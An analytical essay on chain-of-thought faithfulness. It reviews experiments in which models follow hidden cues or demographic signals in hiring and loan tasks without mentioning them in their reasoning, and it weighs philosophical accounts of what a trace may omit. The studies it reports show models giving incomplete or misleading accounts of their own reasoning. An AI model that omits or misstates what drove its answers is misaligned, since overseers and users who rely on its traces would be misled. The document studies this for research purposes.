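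These rates are all uncertain. Young writes that the models keep much the same order under both classifiers, but Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh on one and first on the other, and he didn't check either classifier against human labels. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, possibly because Young's cues were more explicit. He ran each version of a question only once, so some switches may have come from small changes in wording rather than from what the cue said. Still, neither classifier found a model that acknowledged every cue.

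A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. When Young searched for words related to the cue, he found them in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. He interprets the gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, whether or not the prompt contains a cue.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from such experiments. They ran a version with three small models and three cues: a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata tags, and black squares that marked an option. In every setting, about 80 per cent or more of the traces failed to acknowledge a cue that had switched the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a trace is a compressed account and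 may describe part of the reasoning correctly while leaving out an influence.

They first judged the same traces by two other measures. One replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. The share that passed ranged from none in some settings to about 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares and 72 per cent for the larger Qwen-3-32B. The other is Tutek and colleagues' method of removing a reasoning step from the model's parameters. More than half of the testable traces for Llama-3.2-3B passed, but none of the 83 for Gemma-3-4B did on one set of questions with the professor cue.

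These results show whether the trace, or the information in one of its steps, affects the answer. The cue experiments measure something else, so the two don't conflict. A trace can strongly affect the answer and still omit the most important influence on it, which is why Barez and colleagues distinguish a causal trace from a faithful one.

Zaman and Srivastava next gave the models a larger budget. They sampled 128 traces per question rather than asking for longer ones, because a model may stop early anyway. They kept the traces that led to the cued answer and estimated how often at least one of k such traces would acknowledge the cue. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor cue, the figure reached nearly 90 per cent at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 50 per cent, and with the tags or the black squares, extra samples made little difference for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava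 take the steep rise for the professor cue as a sign of incompleteness, since more attempts would not help a model that could never report the cue.

But the figure would rise even if acknowledgment were a matter of luck. If each trace independently acknowledges the cue with probability p, then

chance of at least one acknowledgment in k traces = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Gemma's single traces acknowledged the professor about 18 per cent of the time. If each trace independently has that chance, at least one of 16 will acknowledge the professor 96 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Zaman and Srivastava observed. They reply that luck would produce similar growth for every cue, but this is true only if single traces acknowledge every cue at a similar rate. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance after 16 traces is only 8 per cent. Their judge model was also unreliable. When they checked 100 of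 its verdicts by hand, only 36 per cent of the traces it had accepted acknowledged the cue, and such errors accumulate as more traces are sampled.

The result does show that Gemma can describe the professor's influence. But a reader normally gets only one trace, and four times in five it would not have mentioned the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a cue differs from lying about it. In one of their examples, a model is asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a cue, it correctly answers "closed". With metadata tags that point to "open", it writes that the path must be "unobstructed" and concludes that it must be open. The claim is false about electricity, but if the model relied on it, the trace reports that step correctly. The trace's fault is that it omits the cue.

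However, calling a trace incomplete does not excuse the omission. Anyone defending the omission has to show that the trace did not need to include the cue.

### Influence that passes through the trace

One defence of omitting the cue is that it shaped the stated steps, which then produced the answer. If so, the trace does report what led to the answer, and the cue is part of how the trace came about.

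Zaman and Srivastava tested how much of the cue's influence takes this route by mixing prompts and traces, using only traces that did not mention the cue. To measure the direct effect, they added the cue to the prompt but kept the trace the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left the cue out of the prompt but inserted the trace the model had written with the cue present.

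| Effect | Prompt | Trace written | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | with cue | without cue | no cue in either |
| Indirect | without cue | with cue | no cue in either |

Each effect is the change in the probability of the cued answer. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and the direct effect was often about as large. The direct effect was mostly larger with the metadata tags, while the indirect effect was mostly larger with the black squares. Part of the traces' effect came from making the other options less likely. For Qwen-3-32B with the tags, the indirect effect was negative. The text made the cued answer less likely on average, so the stated steps can't have carried the cue's influence in that case.

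*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines where in a trace the influence enters. Macar and colleagues found 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested option. For each question, they selected one trace that reached this option without mentioning the professor. They cut the trace off after each sentence, moved each partial trace to a prompt without the suggestion, and let the model continue it 100 times. The longer the partial trace, the more often the model chose the suggested option, and the rise was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning". The word "Wait", with which models often start to reconsider, also appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained the suggestion.

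A model can also leave an influence out of a trace that it needs to reach its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models patient records and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. An entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses in these cases, but the model almost never gave it as a factor in its traces. When the researchers added the entry only after the model had settled on an answer, it had about 14 per cent of its usual effect, so most of its influence must have come through the writing of the trace. Unlike a cue, though, the entry may be a legitimate medical reason for the diagnosis.

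The defence is often partly right about how the hint influences the answer. To see whether it justifies the omission, suppose that the model in the sum example did base its answer on its trace. With the note in the prompt, the model is asked whether 36 + 39 is at least 80. It writes "The total is 85, so it is at least 80" and answers yes. If we change the written total to 75 and leave the note in place, it answers no. Once the written total is fixed, the note makes no further difference to the answer.

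But the written total is an effect of the note, and under the rule drawn from Woodward, a trace may not replace a cause with one of its effects. Readers will also assume that the 85 came from adding 36 and 39, and an accurate report would correct that assumption.

The defence is stronger when the steps are sound. In another of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model has to infer the ancient environment of a desert from fossilised wood. Without a cue, it notes that trees once grew there but answers "desert". When the professor favours "forest", it gives the same evidence and answers "forest". A reader can use that argument to check whether "forest" is right without hearing about the professor, but can't use it to predict what the model will do when a professor says "glacier".

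Sound steps are not quite enough even for the first reader. If a cue makes a model reconsider less often, part of the cue's effect is to keep doubts out of the trace. The reader can check every sentence in the trace and still not know that, without the cue, the model would have found an objection.

### Whether any principle permits the omission

A hint that changed the answer is a difference-maker for both Woodward and Strevens. In the 36 + 39 example, removing the note changes the answer from yes to no, so the note passes Woodward's test. It also passes Strevens's test, because the rest of the causal story doesn't entail a yes without it. Full disclosure also requires the trace to mention the note, and so does causal abstraction if some of the test prompts contain notes.

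A proportional trace can still describe the cue coarsely. If the model would have followed any professor, the trace can omit that this one was at Stanford. "Someone's suggestion that the answer was B" may be enough. "Everything in the prompt" is too coarse, because the reader can't learn from it which change to the prompt would have changed the answer.

Strevens's frameworks also allow a trace to omit a hint that changed the answer, because an explanation may take some facts as given. A teacher who writes an answer key into the prompt and tells the model to follow it may want to know only how the model formatted its reply, so the trace can treat the key as background. This omission is acceptable only if the reader already knows both that the hint was there and that the model followed it. In the published experiments, the model has no assurance that the reader knows both, and a reader who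 knows that the prompt quotes a professor may still want to know whether the quotation affected the answer.

On the view that detail depends on the reader, a trace may therefore omit the cue in a few special cases. The other four positions rule this out when the cue changed the answer. If a model cannot tell that a cue influenced it, that is a reason not to accuse it of concealment, but its trace still lacks something the reader needs.

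### When the total and the note are each enough

Cue experiments record no influence when a cue points to the option the model would have chosen anyway, because the answer stays the same. Young counted an answer only if it switched, and all his cues pointed to wrong options. He reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 both harmful and helpful hints on logic puzzles, and that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful ones but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. With a helpful hint, it is harder to say whether the model used the hint, solved the puzzle, or did both.

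Bürger and colleagues use a formula that shows the problem. Let p₁ be the probability of the cued answer with the cue, and p₀ the probability without it. The share of cued answers that must owe something to the cue is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

If the invented model always follows its rules, the note raises the probability of yes from 0 to 1 for 36 + 39, so R = 1. For 36 + 59, the model answers yes with or without the note, so R = 0. Bürger and colleagues stress that R is only a lower bound, because the factor may influence answers that other evidence would also have produced. R = 0 therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the note.

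The simple counterfactual test has the same weakness. Under this test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. When the prompt contains both 36 + 59 and the note, neither the total nor the note counts as a cause, because each is enough to produce the answer without the other.

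Woodward's test, like several others that Harding and colleagues list, changes one factor while holding others fixed, possibly at values they did not actually have. Removing the note changes the answer if we hold the total at 75, and lowering the total changes the answer if we leave the note out, so both the note and the total count as causes.

The result depends on which fixed values the test allows. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses a definition by Joseph Halpern that holds other factors fixed only at their actual values. With the total held at 95, removing the note does not change the answer, so the note alone is not a cause. But the definition also lets us change several factors together, and removing the note while lowering the total changes the answer. The total and the note are therefore a cause together, and a trace that stated this cause would still mention both.

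The tests also have to distinguish cases where two causes both operate from cases where one cause stops the other. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls the first overdetermination and the second preemption. The version of the model that looks for a note first is an example of preemption, because finding a note makes it block its own addition from affecting the answer. If the total is 95, removing the note unblocks the addition, so the answer stays yes. But if we keep the addition blocked, as it was in the actual run, removing the note changes the answer to no, which shows that the note caused the original answer.

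Tests that let other factors take new values need a restriction against switching on processes that had no effect in the actual run. Removing the note would switch on such a process, and if we then lowered the total, the total would seem to be a cause as well.

| Test | Both operate | The note blocks the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor | finds no cause | finds no cause |
| Hold other factors at their actual values | total and note jointly | note |
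| Hold other factors at possibly different values, with the restriction | total and note separately | note |
| Strevens's kernels | one for the total, one for the note | one for the note, and one for the total unless cohesion excludes it |

Strevens's procedure yields one kernel if we start with the total and the model's rules, and another if we start with the note and the rules. It doesn't require imagining a different total or a missing note. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) develops a similar idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of factors that is sufficient for the outcome. The total and the note belong to different sets of this kind.

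Both causes appear in the kernels, but a trace need not report both. Strevens considers an explanation complete if it gives one kernel, so "The total is at least 80, and every such total gets a yes" would be enough. A model could then follow notes whenever it found them and mention them only when its arithmetic gave a different answer.

Woodward's requirement that an explanation answer w-questions gives a better result here. "The total is at least 80, so yes" wrongly suggests that a total of 75 would have led to a no, when the note would still have led to a yes. A trace that mentions only the note wrongly suggests that the answer would have changed without it. "The total is 95, and the note also said yes; either was enough" avoids both mistakes. When two causes are each sufficient, the trace should report both, even though removing just one would not have changed the answer.

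### How to tell the cases apart

Editing the question can show whether each cause is sufficient. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) compares a rule that recomputes an answer with one that copies it from a cue. Both rules give the right answer to the original task, but only recomputing does after the task is edited. Suppose a real model is asked "What is 36 + 59?" alongside a note that gives 95, and it answers 95. If we change the 59 to 39 and leave the note alone, a model that recomputes will answer 75, while a model that copies will still answer 95.

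For the yes-or-no question, we would need one prompt with 36 + 39 and the note, and another with 36 + 59 and no note. If the model answers yes to both, either cause is enough on its own. Researchers should include such cases in their averages or say that they left them out, because selecting cases can change the result. In Pan and Pan's arithmetic tasks, restricting the evaluation to correct answers raised one model's score on a related faithfulness test by 7.4 percentage points.

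To test whether models omit cues for lack of space, researchers could ask for one extra sentence at the end of the trace, naming anything in the prompt that affected the answer. The prompts would also need to include cues that had no effect, since otherwise a model that named every cue would get a perfect score. If the model named only the effective cues, it could have reported them all along. If it still left them out, lack of space would not explain the omission, but the test would not show whether the model was unaware of them or withholding them.

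Neither experiment shows whether the total and the note both operated in a particular run. To find out, researchers would have to run the model on 36 + 59 with the note, then overwrite the note's signal just before it affects the answer, leaving the rest of the network as it was. If the model still answers yes, the total was contributing too, and the trace should report both. If it answers no, the note had blocked the addition, and "The total is at least 80, so yes" would misstate why the model originally answered yes.

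## Which background facts may be taken for granted?

Almost every answer depends on facts that, unlike a hint in the prompt, are so ordinary that nobody would think of stating them. Suppose someone asks the model in the sum example, in English, whether 36 + 59 is at least 80. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, asks for brevity, and the model replies "Yes." It would probably have replied differently if the question had been in a language it can't read, or if its developers had never trained it on arithmetic. Without the request for brevity, it would have written a longer reply, so the request helps to explain why the reply was a single word, though perhaps not why it was yes rather than no.

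All three facts therefore pass the bare counterfactual test. Proportionality doesn't exclude them either, because even with the total fixed at 95, changing the language could change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* includes whether and how causes differ from mere background conditions among the main questions about causation. People separate the two all the time. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) mentions a story about a fatal car accident that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in just a few paragraphs, all relevant to the accident. Anyone explaining the accident would select a few.

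### A fixed range of comparison

*About Norms and Causes* retells an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which someone lights a cigarette and there is an explosion. If this happens at home, a sensible explanation is that gas was leaking, but in an oil refinery it is that someone was smoking. Both explosions needed gas and a flame. Most homes have no gas in the air, so the leak distinguishes this home from others where people smoke without an explosion. Flammable vapour is common in refineries, so the cigarette is the unusual factor there.

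Mackie called the range of cases under comparison a causal field. A fact that holds throughout the field can't explain why the outcome occurred in one case but not another. If the field is English questions to this model under this system prompt, the language, the training and the request for brevity are constant, so the trace can omit them. A developer comparing copies of the model from before and after it learned arithmetic has a different field. There, the total is the same in every case, and the training explains why only the later copies reliably answer yes.

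This justifies an omission only once someone has chosen the field. If every prompt in the field contains the note, the note becomes background too. Strevens's frameworks, which let an explanation presuppose certain facts, have the same weakness.

### Abnormal causes

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that courts rely on a distinction people already make between causes and "mere conditions". According to *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that the distinction is often one of fact rather than legal policy. One of their main criteria for a cause was abnormality. Oxygen is present whether or not a building burns, so we attribute the fire to something unusual, such as a dropped match.

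Later experiments support the idea that people select abnormal causes. In a case discussed in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for her when she needs one. Assistants are allowed to take the pens but professors are not, and people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. In a version where he breaks no rule, they are less inclined to blame him and more inclined to blame the assistant. The paper's definition of causation counts both people's actions as causes, so the rule affects which cause people select, not whether something is a cause.

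"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) includes morals, laws, policies and the proper functioning of machines under the second meaning. By either standard, it is normal for an English-speaking user to write a prompt in English, for a model trained on arithmetic to work as intended, and for a user to ask for brevity, so the trace may omit these facts. An answer key in the prompt is unusual and, in a test, forbidden, so the trace should mention it.

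Abnormality also helps determine which absences are worth mentioning. In an example from *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), several doctors could treat Billy, but only one is assigned to him, and none of them does. We would naturally blame the assigned doctor, because only she was supposed to treat him. Similarly, nobody expects a prompt to contain an answer key, which is another reason, besides Strevens's frameworks, why a trace needn't mention that there wasn't one.

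The two meanings conflict when something is usual but forbidden. If a hiring model always favours women, this preference is normal for the model, but it may violate the employer's policy. *Graded Causation and Defaults* also points out that we can tell the professor broke a rule without knowing whether he caused the problem, but we couldn't if the rule were "don't cause problems". Likewise, if the rule is that an applicant's sex must not influence the decision, we have to know whether it did before we can tell whether the model broke the rule. Abnormality can therefore help us choose among known causes, but we still need the experiment to find them.

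### Explanations that hold in other circumstances

The relationship an explanation depends on may hold widely or only in special circumstances. Woodward calls a relationship stable if it holds widely. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) argues that stability combines two different virtues.

One claim has more breadth than another if it holds in every background circumstance where the other holds, and in some where the other doesn't. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who has the gene, goes bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and have somewhere to do it. "The gene causes risk-taking" has more breadth because it also holds where people with the gene take other risks instead, such as driving recklessly.

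A claim provides more guidance if it states more of the conditions under which the relationship holds. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "a high level of low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" apply to the same patients, because only the low-density kind is a major risk. But a doctor can use the second claim to identify which patients to worry about.

A background circumstance, in their sense, is any state of affairs about which the stated cause and effect give no explicit information. The language of the prompt is one such circumstance for the claim that the answer depends on whether the total is at least 80. If the model follows the same rule in every language it reads, the trace can omit the language, because adding "in English" would narrow the claim needlessly. The trace can also omit the model's training, unless a reader might apply the explanation to a model without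 it. It is less clear whether the trace can omit an instruction to be brief. The instruction probably makes no difference to 36 + 59, but if a model makes more mistakes on long sums when it has to be brief, a reader would need to know about the instruction.

Whether the prompt contains the note is also a background circumstance in this sense. When the note is present, the answer for a total of 75 is yes, so the claim about the total no longer holds. Stability therefore justifies omitting the language from the trace but not the note, regardless of which is unusual.

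Breadth and guidance can conflict, and Blanchard and colleagues think the right balance depends on the purpose. They imagine a treatment that usually helps patients with one variant of a gene, but patients with another variant sometimes recover and sometimes get worse. "The treatment causes recovery" covers more recoveries, but a doctor who wants to avoid harm needs the claim restricted to the first variant. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's next answer is in much the same position as the doctor, so guidance usually matters more for traces.

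### When the model favours some people

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

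Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as a match between the concepts that influenced the answer and the concepts that the explanations imply were influential. For a question x and a concept C, such as the candidates' ages, the actual effect is

CE(x, C) = average over other values c′ of D(answers when C = c′ ‖ answers to x)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The implied effect, EE(x, C), is how often the explanations indicate that C mattered, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all the concepts in the question.

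To estimate these effects, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version, which gives a noisy estimate, so they used a hierarchical statistical model to combine information from different questions. They assumed that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though possibly in different directions.

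On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these scores don't establish which model is the most faithful. Explanations can also score highly while almost never mentioning anything that mattered. If three concepts have effects of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the explanations mention them 0, 1 and 2 per cent of the time, the correlation is 1.

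The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its stated reason was that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The mention of wealth had apparently made it decline to choose, possibly because of its safety training.

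This case counts against using abnormality alone to decide what a trace may omit. The developers probably wanted the model not to choose between people on the basis of a stereotype, so it was functioning properly when it declined to. Yet the explanation falsely suggests that the ambiguity would have been enough without the information about wealth.

### The hiring experiments

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate kept the differences in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

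For three leading models, the description of Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons first, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The claim that the model favours Black applicants is therefore unstable, and a more useful one would say under which instructions it holds. Details that most readers would treat as background can determine whether an applicant's race affects the decision.

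Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. None of the reasoning acknowledged either factor. In separate experiments on open models, they found the internal directions associated with race and gender and set them to a neutral value, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender contributed to the gaps.

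Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such influences without choosing them in advance. A language model proposed factors that might matter, then wrote pairs of applications with each factor strengthened or weakened. The researchers counted a factor as an unverbalized bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In hiring, they found a bias towards women, typically of 3 to 5 points, in five of seven models.

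In a loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where its decisions differed. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

The criterion has a gap because it counts a factor as cited even when the trace dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic details in loan decisions and called them irrelevant. If such a detail affected the decision, the trace contains a misstatement, which is worse than an omission. The figures for individual pairs are also uncertain, because Arcuschin and colleagues sampled only one response to each version. For example, if 193 of 2,500 decisions changed in favour of minority applicants and 100 changed the other way, the net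 difference would be 3.7 points. If chance changes are equally likely in both directions, as many as 200 of those 293 changes could be due to chance, and in those cases there may have been no religious influence for the trace to include.

### One applicant or many

An invented hiring model shows why a constant bias can look like a background fact. The model gives each résumé a whole number of points, adds one point if the applicant is a woman, and offers an interview if the total is at least 10.

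| Points for the résumé | Man | Woman | Does the applicant's sex make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | interview | interview | no |
| 9 | no interview | interview | yes |
| 6 | no interview | no interview | no |

The extra point for women is as constant a feature of this model as its training on arithmetic. Consider a woman who gets an interview with 9 points, including the extra one, but would not have got it with 8. If we compare her only with versions of herself who have better or worse résumés, her sex and the extra point stay the same, so only the résumé seems to matter. If we compare her with a man who has the same résumé, he gets 8 points and no interview, and her sex explains the difference. Both comparisons are correct, so a trace that gives only her 9 points leaves out a difference-maker, because it reflects only the comparison between résumés.

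The disposition itself makes a difference only when we compare this model with one that lacks it. But the trace can report the disposition's effect without describing the model's whole history. "She got an interview because her résumé scored 9 and being a woman counted in her favour" is enough.

If 4 per cent of résumés score exactly 9, women have an interview rate 4 percentage points higher than men with the same résumés. That is about the size of the real effects in hiring, yet sex makes no difference for the other 96 per cent. A trace for a woman with 12 points may therefore state that her résumé was more than good enough, but not that she needed 10 points, because she needed only 9. Her sex did not affect whether she got the interview, but it did affect how much lower she could have scored and still got it.

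### Which cases a trace must answer for

A trace's explanation should hold for all the cases that its user intends to judge by the same standard. For a hiring model, these are all the people who might apply for the job, not just variations on one résumé. The model must not choose the cases after reaching its answer, since it could then exclude any comparison that would reveal an influence on that answer. A trace may take a fact for granted if the fact is the same in all these cases, or if the stated explanation would still hold when the fact varied.

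Under the rule, a trace may omit that the prompt is in English, but it should mention an applicant's command of English if that changed the result. In the loan task, two Gemma models approved applicants with signs of good English 3.5 and 4.8 points more often. A bank might consider that factor legitimate or unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues leave this to the user to judge, and users can't judge a factor they don't know about.

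To apply the rule, researchers would need to fix the range beforehand and run each application many times with one factor changed. This would show which applicants the factor affected and its average effect. They should also translate the prompts and remove the request for brevity. If either change altered the decisions, researchers could no longer take that background fact for granted.

A simulatability test could then show whether a developer may disclose a standing bias once, in the model's documentation, instead of in every affected trace. A notice such as "this model favours women by about 4 points on average" would be enough for this purpose if readers could use it to predict the decision for an applicant of the other sex as accurately as they could from traces that said whether sex had affected each decision. Otherwise, every affected trace would have to mention the bias.

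## How large must an influence be, and can a trace say too much?

The biases in the loan and hiring experiments moved approval rates by only a few percentage points, so most of the decisions would have been the same without them. Almost every word in a prompt has some effect of this kind, usually a much smaller one. A trace can't mention them all, so it must be allowed to leave out influences below some cut-off.

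### Measuring a small influence

When a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question, we can compare how likely that answer was with and without some factor in the prompt. The table does this for five factors, each from a different question. The share of yes answers that each factor accounts for is the lower bound from the cue experiments, (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁.

| Probability of yes, without → with the factor | Difference | Share of yes answers it accounts for, at least | Does it make yes the likelier answer? |
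|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.02 | 3% | no, yes was already likelier |
| 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.80 | 89% | yes |
| 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 | 4% | yes |
| 0.01 → 0.49 | 0.48 | 98% | no |
| 0.001 → 0.02 | 0.019 | 95% | no |

All the scales count the move from 0.10 to 0.90 as large, but they disagree about most of the other moves. If a trace must state any factor that changes which answer is more likely, it has to mention one that moved the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 but may omit one that moved it from 0.01 to 0.49. If it must instead state any factor that changes the probability by at least 0.05, it may omit the first and has to mention the second. Siegel, Heess and colleagues used these two moves in 2024 to criticise tests that look only at the top answer, as they recall in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025).

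The share is usually the better scale for a trace, because a trace explains an answer the model has given. Suppose the last row describes a model that approves a dangerous dose of a drug. The factor raises the chance of approval by less than 2 percentage points, but at least 95 per cent of the approvals given when it is present would not have happened without it, and a doctor reading one of those approvals would want to know about the factor. The share is no use for factors that worked against the answer, such as the herbicide in Railton's example, because it is negative for them.

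### Small influences that add up

A cut-off can also exclude everything that mattered. Suppose a loan application has twenty small merits, and without them a model would approve it with a probability of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9). Each merit multiplies the odds of approval by 1.25. Together they multiply the odds by about 87, which raises the probability to 0.91. Removing any one merit lowers the probability only to 0.89. No merit changes the probability by as much as 0.10, whatever order we add them in, so a trace with that cut-off could omit all twenty and give no reason for the approval.

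Sometimes a coarser description solves the problem. If all twenty merits are signs that the applicant lives in a wealthy area, the trace can give the wealthy area as the cause. For a given number of signs, it makes no difference which ones they are, so this is an ordinary case of conditional irrelevance. If the merits have nothing in common, the trace can still state truthfully that many small points added up and none was decisive. Citing only one of them, such as a steady job, would mislead readers, because they would expect the model to reject the same applicant without it.

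The cut-off therefore has to apply to groups of factors as well as single ones. Twenty factors form about a million possible groups, which is too many to test, so researchers would have to choose groups that a reader would recognise and care about, such as everything in the application that hints at wealth.

### Scoring explanations by what they mention

Siegel and colleagues studied the opposite problem, explanations that mention too much. They tested 75 models from 13 families on three sets of common-sense questions. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into each question, kept the 5 per cent of insertions that sounded most natural, and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation contained the new word. One question was whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. The model answered with 99.8 per cent confidence that the text left this open. After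 they inserted "greyish" before "building" in the text, it answered with 93.8 per cent confidence that the text implied he was outdoors, but its explanation didn't mention "greyish".

The simplest score, the counterfactual test, comes from Atanasova and colleagues in 2023:

score = answer-changing words that the explanation mentions ÷ all answer-changing words

A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the question includes every inserted word. A reader would learn nothing from this explanation about which words mattered.

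The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) fixes this by also counting the words that had little effect. The score is the correlation between whether the explanation mentions a word (1 or 0) and how much probability the word moved from some answers to others. An explanation that repeats everything mentions words with little effect as often as influential ones, so it can't get a positive score. Siegel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the expected correlation is zero whenever mentions are independent of effects.

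The phi-CCT, a simplified version of the CCT, replaces the amount of probability moved with a 1 if the top answer changed and a 0 if it didn't. This cut-off treats a change from 0.49 to 0.51 as important and a change from 0.01 to 0.49 as unimportant, yet the phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in CCT scores. Borderline cases were rare in these experiments. The choice of cut-off may therefore matter little for ranking models but a good deal for a single trace.

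Both correlations have a bias towards short explanations. Let H be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, F the share of harmless words they mention, and k the number of answer-changing words for each harmless one. Then

phi-CCT = √k × (H − F) ÷ √[(kH + F) × (k(1 − H) + 1 − F)]

Here is what the formula gives for two invented styles of explanation:

| Style | H | F | phi-CCT if half the words change the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
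|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Thorough | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, even though the explanations are the same. The 1.4 per cent figure is the actual one for Qwen2.5-72B on one of the three question sets. When hardly any words matter, nearly everything a thorough explanation mentions makes no difference, and the correlation penalises the explanation heavily for including it.

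Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a third score, F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot H against F for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, where 0.5 means that mentions carry no information and 1 is perfect. A model that could write both of the invented styles would score 0.79, however rare the answer-changing words were. The score measures how well a model can tell influential words from harmless ones, whatever level of detail we ask for, but it doesn't determine how much a trace should mention.

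All the scores rose with a model's accuracy on the questions, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Training models to follow instructions let people control the length of explanations but didn't clearly improve the trade-off between H and F.

These results have large limitations. The test counts a word as mentioned even if the explanation calls it irrelevant, but doesn't count a synonym. If the question already contained a sufficient reason for the answer and the researchers inserted another, the answer wouldn't change, so the test would not detect the second reason, just as it would not detect the note in the sum example when the total is 95. Siegel and colleagues also point out that on common-sense questions, a capable model may reason as people expect. A human-sounding explanation could then be right even if the model had no knowledge of its own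 reasoning.

### Steps that change nothing

Mentioning a harmless word is a small case of over-inclusion, but a trace can also contain whole paragraphs of reasoning that had no effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues looked for such reasoning by altering the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences, since developers had not yet trained models to reason at length.

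| What they did to the trace | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cut it short | the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, and more than 60% on algebra |
| Added a mistake and let the model continue | much the same pattern |
| Reworded it | accuracy hardly changed |
| Replaced it with dots | no gain in accuracy over having no trace |

The last two results suggest that the benefit came from what the traces meant, rather than from information hidden in their wording or the extra computing time. On seven of the eight sets, the model with 175 billion parameters changed its answer less often after reasoning than one with 13 billion did.

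That does not necessarily contradict Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models are more faithful, because Lanham and colleagues measured how much the answer relied on the trace, whereas Siegel and colleagues measured whether explanations mentioned what had affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues themselves note that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed can be faithful.

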